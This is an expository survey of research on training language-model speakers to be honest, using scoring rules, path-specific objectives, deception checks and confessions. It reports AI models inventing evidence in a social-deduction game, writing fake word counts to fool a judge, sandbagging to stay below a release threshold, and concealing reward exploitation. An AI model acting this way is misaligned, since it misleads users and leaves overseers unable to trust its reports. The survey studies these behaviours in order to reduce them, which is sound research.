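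The crewmates were small models with 1.5 billion parameters. Without training, they won less than 20% of their games. Adding both signals to ordinary reinforcement learning doubled their win rate compared with reinforcement learning alone. Sarkar and colleagues then trained crewmates and impostors against each other in turns, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

Reinforcement learning alone damaged the crewmates' ability to identify the impostor. Even models that started with this ability soon voted for everyone with equal probability. Adding the listening loss greatly raised the win rate and accounted for most of the improvement. Sarkar and colleagues call the further gain from the speaking reward "relatively small" and note that the models already shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it.

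Even this small gain might not be due to the speaking reward, because the version with the reward also gave the listening loss a weight of 3.0, while the version without it used 0.1. Sarkar and colleagues chose these weights to keep training stable. The experiment is good evidence that training listeners on the truth helps a team, but weak evidence that rewarding speakers for listeners' accurate beliefs adds much.

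### True conclusions from invented evidence

The trained crewmates often accused the right player but made up the evidence. In one sample discussion, a crewmate called Green gave the wrong location for the body and said Red had killed Blue, who was still alive and spoke next. Red was the impostor, and the others voted Red out.

The speaking reward depends only on listeners' beliefs about who the impostor is, not on their beliefs about who was in which room. "I saw Red leave the room" is likely to change more votes than "I suspect Red, but I saw nothing", so if Red is the impostor, a speaker who saw nothing gets a higher reward for inventing the sighting.

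The scout would do the same if it could give reasons. Suppose a site is good but dry, and a doubtful listener would assign a probability of 0.6 to the site being good after hearing "good" and 0.8 after hearing "good, and it has water". Inventing the water raises the scout's reward by 0.2w. If the program also scores the listener's belief about water with the same weight, and the lie lowers the listener's probability that the site is dry from 0.5 to 0.1, the lie also lowers the reward by 0.4w, so the scout does better without it.

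Training the listeners does not fix this. The listening loss trains a crewmate to trust a kind of sentence to the extent that it has helped identify the impostor, and an invented sighting helps a great deal when it names the right player. "I saw" then comes to mean little more than "I accuse". That is harmless while only honest accusers use the phrase. But Sarkar and colleagues found that impostors copied the crewmates' way of talking, and that crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, so they sometimes helped the impostor.

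Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the false statements may come from poor memory, since small models often fail to recall details precisely. Some of the statements would then be errors rather than lies, but the reward would still do nothing to correct them.

A natural fix is to score the supporting statements as well as the conclusion. Wei and colleagues came close to this with the penalty they imposed on their simulated prosecutor, although the main reward was for persuading the juror, not for accuracy. The penalty was 0.3 for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic that a second model found in the speeches. It reduced coercion more than distortion, the category that includes invented evidence. Training the smaller model with the penalty increased the shift in the juror's belief by about 27%, compared with about 75% (from 0.49 to 0.86) without it. When Wei and colleagues first had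 the smaller model imitate clean speeches by a stronger model, misconduct fell by 72% instead of 57%, and persuasion improved slightly more.

### Paying for the right degree of confidence

Adding up listeners' probabilities on the truth, as Sarkar and colleagues did, also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a crewmate thinks Red is the impostor with probability 0.5 and gives two other players 0.25 each. If it convinces a listener of these same probabilities, the listener's probability on the truth will average 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375. If it convinces the listener that Red is certainly guilty, the average is 0.5. A crewmate trained only to inform its team therefore gets more reward by sounding surer than it is, for example by inventing evidence.

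Taking the logarithm of the listener's probability removes this incentive. Making the listener certain that Red is guilty would now bring an unlimited loss in the half of cases where Red is innocent, and the average reward is highest when the listener's probabilities match the speaker's own. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules, and designers more often apply them to probabilities the speaker states directly. The logarithm also makes it easier to keep the scout honest, because any positive weight is enough if the listener fully believes its messages.

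In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama 2 7B with a reward of this kind. They took a trivia question with a known answer and asked the model for a paragraph on the topic. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability on the correct one. Before this stage, the model had learned to express doubt by imitating summaries of multiple paragraphs it had written in response to the same request. If 90% of those paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary would state it with about 90% confidence.

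Band and colleagues compared the trained model, which included phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" in its paragraphs, with a version trained only for factual correctness. Readers of the trained model's paragraphs were about as accurate or more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which the model had not been trained on. Nothing rewarded the model for misleading readers, so the experiment shows that the reward can reduce overconfidence but doesn't test whether it can outweigh an incentive to lie.

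### Training a house seller

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, studied speakers that do have such a motive. In their main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The five relevant facts are whether the house is big, has a garage, has a basement, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood. Each buyer wants a different combination, and the seller can tell the truth about a fact, lie about it or leave it out.

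Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far the conversation moved the buyer from the truth:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of seller's turns

The distance is the sum of the gaps between each of the five facts and the buyer's belief about it, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. A language model estimates the beliefs from the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts out wrong about two facts, hears three honest replies and ends up right about all five. The score is (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67, and a negative score means the buyer learned something. Using this score as a penalty rewards the speaker for making the buyer's beliefs more accurate over a whole conversation.

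Belief misalignment detects omissions that a count of false statements misses. In another example, a support agent sells a heavy laptop without a touchscreen to a customer who wants a light one with a touchscreen. Asked about the screen, the agent praises how responsive the panel feels. The agent never tells an outright lie, so the count of deceptive statements is zero, but belief misalignment is high because the customer comes away wrong about three of the five features.

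Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 annotators rate the deceptiveness of 60 conversations from four tasks to see which measure best fits people's judgments. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for the share of false statements and 0.738 for a measure that counts every change in the buyer's beliefs, in any direction. With only 60 conversations, the true correlation for belief misalignment could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over the last measure could be due to chance.

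The next table shows results from the house task. KTO and PPO are two reinforcement-learning methods. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled misalignment to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| The developer's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
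| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the paper's main comparison, misalignment falls from 0.49 with the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 with the PPO seller. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as a 77.6% reduction "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but task reward also falls by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The reported standard deviations are large (0.21 and 0.26), but they measure variation between individual conversations. With 2,400 held-out test conversations, the averages would be precise to about 0.01, so the drop in reward would be far too large to be due to chance.

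Honesty may not have caused the drop, however. The KTO seller rewarded only for the task also ended at 0.40, so this training seems to have hurt sales regardless of what it rewarded. Imitating filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 without lowering task reward. The results therefore leave open how much task reward must fall to cut misalignment further, from 0.25 to 0.11. Some loss would be natural, because an honest seller should lose the buyers who don't want the house.

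The 77.6% figure is also hard to interpret because it depends on where zero falls on the scale. Abdulhai and colleagues report that raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5 before rescaling. If they stretched that range evenly, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would have a misalignment score of 0.67. On that assumption, the instruction-tuned seller, at 0.49, was already leaving buyers better informed on average, and the PPO seller improved their beliefs about three times as fast. This is a real gain, but it does not mean that training removed three-quarters of the deception. The PPO seller also started from the base model, whose misalignment was 0.42.

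It is unclear how far the seller's honesty extends. The paper lists one set of facts about the house and describes them as fixed across the generated conversations, although one of its worked examples uses a different house. If training used only one house, a seller could score well by memorising five answers. Asking a model to be honest was unreliable. When told to be truthful, the instruction-tuned Llama 3-70B had a misalignment of 0.75, higher than without the request.

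### What the designer has to supply

In all these experiments, the designer knew the truth. The game program recorded who the impostor was, the seller's instructions listed the facts about the house, and the trivia questions came with answers. Speakers are most useful where nobody else knows the answer, so the designer has to train them on cases that can be checked and hope that honesty carries over to cases that can't.

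Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that such training cannot guarantee this. They consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe, such as whether the sun was shining when the weather records contain only temperature, rain and wind. The system could learn to report what it believes or to give the answers it predicts the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward. After training, their answers differ in cases where the evaluators would be wrong. For example, a scout trained at sites that an inspector has checked could learn to report what the inspector would find, and would then say "good" at a site whose pollution the inspector would miss.

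The theorem shows that no method that trains on behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. It does not estimate how often such training would produce a dishonest one.

The designer also needs to measure the listener's beliefs. Sarkar and colleagues could read them directly from the crewmates' networks. This isn't possible with people, so training for human audiences uses a simulated reader. Band and colleagues trained a model this way and then tested it on people, whose results closely matched those of simulated readers. This check matters because errors in estimating the listener's beliefs make the reward inaccurate.

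Someone must also choose the list of facts that the reward covers. If the list omits the roof, a seller loses no reward by lying about it. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that listed facts can also cause problems when they are related. A seller may truthfully say that a house has many bathrooms, and a buyer may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. If bedrooms are on the list, the seller can be penalized for the true statement. If a small house has many bedrooms, falsely calling it big can improve the buyer's estimate of the number of bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connections out of their experiments because annotators would have found the conversations hard to judge.

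How the listener forms beliefs also matters. Abdulhai and colleagues did not instruct their buyer to suspect the seller, and they note that deception would look milder with a sceptical buyer, whose beliefs would hardly move. A training reward based on a sceptical buyer would also give the seller less reason to be honest, for the same reason that a wary listener raises the scout's threshold.

If the listener learns alongside the speaker, the two can settle on a private code. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes stopped talking and voted out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the impostor knew the code or a crewmate didn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's network fixed. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes a similar precaution,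 in which only the speaker learns, so the listener cannot adapt to new uses of words.

Training can teach a speaker to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed listener. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), speakers learned to describe a target so that a fixed listener model could pick it out. The speaker that did best with the model succeeded 93% of the time, but only 86% of the time with people. Another fell from 80% to 68%, while a third did almost equally well with both, at 88% and 87%. Band and colleagues had to correct a similar weakness in their simulated reader, whose probabilities did not have to add up to 1. A paragraph could therefore have received a high reward by making the reader confident in several conflicting answers at once. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the total strayed from 1, and another when the model's writing moved too far from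 its style before reinforcement learning.

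## Training objectives that ignore gains made through the listener

A belief-accuracy reward works only if the training program has access to the truth. Another approach avoids this requirement by keeping the speaker's task reward but ignoring, during training, any part of it that comes from changing the listener. A successful lie is then rewarded no more than a failed one. To isolate that part of the reward, the designer has to trace how an action leads to reward.

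### Tracing the routes from message to reward

A causal influence diagram is a map of a decision problem. It has one node for each variable: squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that the variable at its tail directly affects the one at its head, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. For the scout, the part of the diagram that leads to its reward is a single chain:

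site quality → scout's message → listener's visit → scout's reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent could gain by controlling. Under a definition from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it benefits from its own effect on that variable. This is the case if the agent's expected reward would change when its best action stayed fixed but the variable took the value it would have had after some other action.

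At a bad site, the scout's best message to a trusting listener is "good", which earns the scout a reward of 1. If the scout said "good" but the listener reacted as if it had heard "bad", the scout would earn 0. The scout therefore has an incentive to control whether the listener visits.

The diagram shows where such incentives can arise, even if the payoffs are unknown. For a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Such a path does not guarantee the incentive. For instance, the scout gains nothing by influencing a listener that ignores it.

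This test doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest influence. A scout that shares the listener's payoffs also has a path from its message through the visit to its reward, and it earns that reward by telling the truth.

### Cutting a path out of the objective

Farquhar and colleagues use the diagram to change what the agent learns. The designer picks out what they call the delicate state, a part of the environment that the agent should not use as a means to its ends. A state is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical for a designer to decide which beliefs a system should promote. A listener's beliefs also qualify when the designer doesn't know which of them are true.

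Let R(a, z) be the reward when the agent takes action a and the delicate state is z. Let Z(a) be the state's value after action a, and Z(d) the value it would have had after a default action d.

ordinary objective = average of R(a, Z(a))

path-specific objective = average of R(a, Z(d))

The agent chooses the action a that maximizes the average. Z(d) is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so the agent can't raise the path-specific objective by changing the delicate state, though all other effects of the action still count toward that objective.

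Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river. The agent can take the long way round, try the short path, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Earns 1, trip ends | Earns 1, trip ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10, trip ends |
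| Barge | Earns 0, person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, which makes barging and then taking the short path worth 0. An agent with this objective therefore takes the long way and earns 1.

The agent still responds to changes it did not aim for, so if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person in by mistake. It then used the empty path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They acknowledge that a penalty for barging would solve this simple problem, but their method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

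### Estimating what would have happened

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways for the designer to estimate Z(d). The most principled is to choose a default policy that the designer trusts and simulate how the delicate state would evolve under it. A designer who can't simulate the whole system but knows roughly how the state changes by itself can use a simple rule for that change instead. Otherwise, the designer can keep the state at its present value, as in the ice-cream example, which is reasonable if the state would not have changed much anyway. Whatever the method, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

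Experiments in the real environment generally can't measure the path-specific objective over several steps. Suppose a recommender system shows a user an article that leads them to visit the site more often, and the extra visits bring in clicks and change the user's tastes. The objective counts the clicks from the extra visits but uses the tastes the user would have had without them, and no real run can show both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the objective in a simulator, where a program can set variables separately.

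Farquhar and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The researchers trained a population of recommenders and, every ten steps, replaced the worst with copies of the best. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence loyalty, and changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy accordingly.

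All three ways of estimating users' preferences reduced preference drift by similar amounts over 2,000 steps, though the simulated default policy reduced it slightly more than the others. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations shifted them a little, and accurate ones shifted them more because an accurate system keeps showing users the same topics.

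The objective no longer rewarded changing preferences, but good recommendations still changed them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and their method is safe only for stable states. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. The stability condition can also fail when a speaker is trained this way. If its reward favours short messages, the speaker may drop a warning and leave the listener misinformed, even though it gains nothing from the listener's mistake.

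### Intention and deception in causal terms

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) also defines intention using the distinction between effects an agent aims for and effects it merely has. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent if the same outcome were guaranteed after it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

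The test must be more careful when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but would not give for any one of these benefits alone. If she were guaranteed only the tax deduction whether or not she gave, keeping the money would still not be as good as giving it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good, and they count every outcome in that set as intended. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is not in the set.

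Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an agent to intend an outcome if and only if the decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect the reward, which is also the condition for a control incentive. They also define intention using only how the agent's behaviour changes when its circumstances change. This definition matches the one based on the agent's own model of the world if the agent adapts optimally and only to gain reward. A half-trained agent may not adapt this way, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it intends.

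Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception built on these ideas. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. A speaker deceives a listener about a statement when

- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision,
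- the listener believes the statement and it is false, and
- the speaker does not believe it.

A scout that says "good" at every site meets all three conditions when a trusting listener visits a bad one. The listener acts as if it had seen that the site was good. The scout would send the same message whether the site was good or bad, so by this test it doesn't believe that the site is good. It also intends the visit, because it would do just as well by saying "bad" if that guaranteed a visit too.

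This definition covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, if someone has listed the relevant fact. It excludes honest mistakes and side effects. A speaker trained on an objective that leaves out the path through the listener has no incentive to cause the listener's decision. It therefore doesn't deceive in this sense, though the listener may still end up with false beliefs.

### Two signalling games

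Sahbane and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to signals in two small games. In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack. It also earns 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

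With ordinary training, the signaller always defends. Weak signallers are rare, so the target does best to attack only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then earns 2 by bluffing and only 1 by retreating.

Sahbane and colleagues cut the causal link from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training by fixing the target's behaviour in advance. The target's behaviour then adds the same amount to the signaller's reward whatever the signaller does. The signaller's action affects only whether it earns the reward of 1 for suitable behaviour, so a weak signaller learns to retreat. When the signaller later plays against the real target, this honesty lowers its average reward from 2.9 to 2.8. The target now attacks exactly when it should, which raises the target's average from 0.9 to 1.

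The signaller became honest because the remaining reward happened to favour the revealing action. If weak signallers also preferred to defend, they would keep defending after the path was cut, and the target would still mistake them for strong ones. This would no longer be deception under the causal definition, because they would be defending for its own sake, but the target would be no better informed.

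In the other game, the speaker sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and sends one of these numbers to the listener, which bets on the number the speaker saw. The speaker usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the listener bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the next after 2. With ordinary training, the speaker reports honestly nine times in ten and lies otherwise. The listener still does best to follow the speaker's reports.

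All of the speaker's reward in this game comes through the listener. When the training objective ignores that reward, every message earns the same amount, and the speaker learns nothing. The listener has to guess and is right a third of the time, whereas it would have been right 90% of the time with the speaker that sometimes lied. As Sahbane and colleagues point out, an agent trained this way won't deceive the listener, but it won't teach the listener or coordinate with it either.

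### Why the scout learns nothing

The scout is rewarded only for visits, so its message, like the speaker's in the number game, can affect its reward only through the listener. Suppose the default is silence, and the listener stays away when the scout is silent. The path-specific objective then gives the scout 0 for both "good" and "bad" at every site, so it chooses between them at random. The two agents end up in the babbling equilibrium.

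Using an honest scout as the default policy doesn't give the real scout a reason to be truthful either. The listener in the program's calculation then visits the good sites and avoids the bad ones, so the real scout earns 1 at good sites and 0 at bad ones, whatever it reports. Subtracting 1 from the scout's reward for every visit, to cancel what its report gained, would also leave it indifferent between reports.

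When the training objective includes what the scout gains from a visit, a reward for the accuracy of the listener's belief has to outweigh that gain to keep the scout honest. If the objective leaves out the visit but still counts the listener's belief, any positive weight on accuracy is enough, as long as the message has some effect on that belief. The designer again needs to know the truth, but no longer has to know how much the scout would gain by lying.

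A speaker that already has a language may also do better than one that starts from random symbols. If every message earns the same reward, that reward does not push a language model away from the habits it learned earlier, including honest ones. Sahbane and colleagues did not test this, since their speakers were agents in toy games with no earlier training.

### Accepting only policies that pass a deception check

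Sahbane and colleagues' alternative lets the speaker gain by influencing the listener, but not by deceiving it. They call it shielding, a term for methods that monitor an agent and replace unsafe behaviour with safe behaviour. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. When the learning program finds a policy that earns more reward, a checker runs it in every possible situation and tests the three conditions for deception, comparing the new policy with the current one to determine intention. If the speaker deceives the listener in any situation, the program rejects the new policy. Otherwise, the new policy replaces the current one in later comparisons.

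In both games, the speaker learned the best honest policy. It did as well in the war game as a speaker trained with the path-specific objective, and better in the number game, where the listener now received a true report every time.

A shield would help the scout too. If the scout begins with honest reports and a trusting listener, it could raise its average from 0.3 to 1 by always saying "good", but the checker would detect deception at the bad sites and reject the change, so both agents would keep their 0.3. But if the listener ignores messages from the start, a scout that always says "good" passes the check, because its message neither causes a visit nor creates a false belief.

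Sahbane and colleagues kept the listener's behaviour fixed. They could justify this because their speaker had a motive to deceive only one time in ten, so trusting it remained sensible. The scout has a motive to deceive at 70% of sites, so a real listener would need some assurance that the shield was working before it visited any of them.

Checking every situation is also practical only in small games. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, and a conversation has far more possible situations. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample instead, which could miss rare lies. Their games lasted a single round, and they don't know whether shielding reliably finds good honest policies in larger problems. The designer must provide an honest starting policy, the statement to check, and a simulator that records whether that statement is true.

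### Confessions with a separate reward

A method that OpenAI tested on a large language model separates rewards more simply. It leaves the model's main answer unchanged and asks for a separate report on it. A scout trained this way would tell the listener "good" and then tell the designer whether that was true. It would keep its reward of 1 for the visit whatever it admitted, and earn a separate reward if the admission was accurate. The scout would still gain by lying to the listener, but lying about it afterwards would not increase its reward for the visit.

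OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report whether they followed their instructions. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to confess. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

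Confession training does not need to simulate a default action, because the confession never affects the task reward. It does affect the reward from the judge, which usually has no record of what happened and has to decide whether the confession is convincing. The model could in principle earn this reward by fooling the judge.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier option. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it tricks them. In its confession, it could deny this and again have a 50% chance of being believed. But it can also point to the exact line that tricks the tests, which the judge can easily verify. Honesty pays whenever

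probability that the judge accepts a true admission > probability that the judge accepts a false denial

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with this method and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, so if half the answers broke instructions, the model would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model did not notice.

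Another experiment used a judge that was easy to fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right. The judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the argument about ease, at least for a fault that is simple to describe and check.

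The argument is weaker when a fault is hard to spot and hard to explain. If a judge would accept a denial 99% of the time but would understand and accept a complicated admission only 90% of the time, the model gets more reward on average by denying the fault. It could also confess to something trivial and leave out something serious. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues also applies here, since a model might learn to admit only what the judge would have found.

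It is also unclear how much dishonesty there was to remove. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it more often said outright that it had failed an instruction, whereas before the run it tended to say it was unsure. This change could reflect either greater thoroughness or greater honesty.

Training worsened the results of one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these confessions as borderline cases. They are also selective communication, because they are true but leave out the motive. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer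 honestly about known problems without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions do not stop the model from misbehaving. Their separation from the task reward is also easy to undo. If a designer penalises answers because of what the model confesses about them, honesty again lowers the model's reward. Confessions are therefore safest when designers use them to find faults in the model or its training tasks and base penalties on other evidence.

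### Confessions from a model trained to conceal

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on a model that did lie about its conduct. Other researchers had trained the model, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B, to exploit invented flaws in a reward system and to deny doing so. One such exploit was to mention countries' populations where they were irrelevant. Because the flaws were invented, an outsider could not recognise most of the resulting answers as attempts to exploit them.

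Dietz and colleagues trained a model to review its own answers honestly, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer, so training the reviewer can't change the answers. OpenAI's method, by contrast, trains the same weights for answering and reviewing. Half the test answers exploited one of the flaws.

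| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Good answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The concealing model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama, reading the answers as an outsider | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on the original Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter trained on the concealing model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The training examples for the last row left out reward exploitation and related topics, so the reviewer had learned to report other kinds of misconduct and extended this to reward exploitation. Some reviews also named the specific invented flaw behind an answer. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that training can get a model to report truthfully what it would otherwise falsify.

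The figures may somewhat overstate the method's performance. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once, tried two to four ways of asking for the review and reported the best. The versions in the table also process the whole conversation again with the adapter on, so they don't use exactly the internal states that produced the answer. When the adapter could use only those original states, average accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. The method also needs more information than confession training, because a stronger model labeled the examples by comparing answers given with and without instructions designed to provoke misconduct. A judge of ordinary answers could not make that comparison.

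Interest in confessions has grown as models' written reasoning has become less revealing. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning exposed misbehaviour substantially less often than that of earlier models, and suggested confessions and the monitoring of internal activity as possible alternatives. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that confessions still worked when a model wrote no reasoning before its answer. But when Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions in place of written reasoning or alongside it, the monitor improved in some tests and did worse in many than with reasoning alone. Many of those tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a report on broken instructions might not mention.

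## Proper scoring rules as rewards for reported probabilities

A confession needs a judge because nobody has a full record of what the model did. When the facts become known later, a designer can score the speaker's report against them instead. Suppose a scout has an imprecise instrument and can only state a probability that a site is good. An inspector later visits the site and finds out whether it is good. The designer then needs a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward.

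Rewarding the scout with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred would encourage exaggeration, as the speaking reward did in Sarkar and colleagues' game. A scout that believes an event has probability 0.3 would average a reward of 0.58 by reporting 0.3 and 0.7 by reporting 0.

### Two formulas that reward honest probabilities

Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by stating the probabilities it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example for weather forecasts in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* (1950). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a survey by Kartik Waghmare and Johanna Ziegel, researchers in meteorology,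 economics and psychology turned such rules into a general method during the 1970s.

Let p be the scout's belief that the site is good and q the probability it states. The outcome y is 1 if the site is good and 0 if it is bad.

Brier reward = −(q − y)²

logarithmic reward = log q at a good site, log(1 − q) at a bad one

To see that the Brier score is proper, average the penalty over the two outcomes, using the scout's own belief:

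p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The scout's report affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the smallest penalty.

For the logarithmic score, the average reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope as q increases is

(p − q) / [q(1 − q)]

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the average reward peaks at q = p.

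The table shows what a scout that believes 0.3 can expect from various reports, with natural logarithms.

| Stated probability | Average Brier reward | Average logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | −1.64 |
| 0.99 | −0.69 | −3.23 |
| 1 | −0.70 | minus infinity |

The Brier score limits the penalty for false certainty, while the logarithmic score does not. Both penalize small exaggerations very little. Overstating a probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty, while overstating it by 0.6 adds 0.36. Even a slight outside gain from reporting a higher number can therefore outweigh the penalty for a small exaggeration. The proofs assume that no such gain exists, so they don't cover a scout whose report also decides whether the listener visits.

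### When the speaker also chooses what to claim

A language model usually chooses both its answer and the stated probability that the answer is right, so it has control over p. Suppose a scout has to name one site and state the probability that it is good. The scout believes its best candidate has a 0.6 probability of being good and another has 0.3, and it knows that a third is a swamp and therefore bad. Under the Brier reward alone, an honest report on the best candidate averages −0.24. Naming the swamp with a stated probability of 0 earns 0, the highest possible score.

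The scout has not lied, since it said the swamp had no chance of being good. But it has withheld its useful knowledge, and its calibration still looks perfect.

Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive if the designer uses the Brier score. The expected reward is then

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest report earns p², which is higher for more likely answers, so the scout does best by naming the site it thinks most promising and stating its real belief about it.

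The same bonus is not enough for the logarithmic score. The table gives the expected reward for answers with different chances of being right, when the reported probability is honest.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
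| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With correctness plus the logarithmic score, a deliberate error beats any answer that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved a general condition for avoiding this. A right answer can incur a larger scoring penalty than a wrong one given with the same stated probability, and the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the biggest such difference. For the Brier score, the difference is never more than 1. For the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough unless the designer prevents the model from stating very low probabilities.

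### Training for correctness and calibration together

A speaker is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

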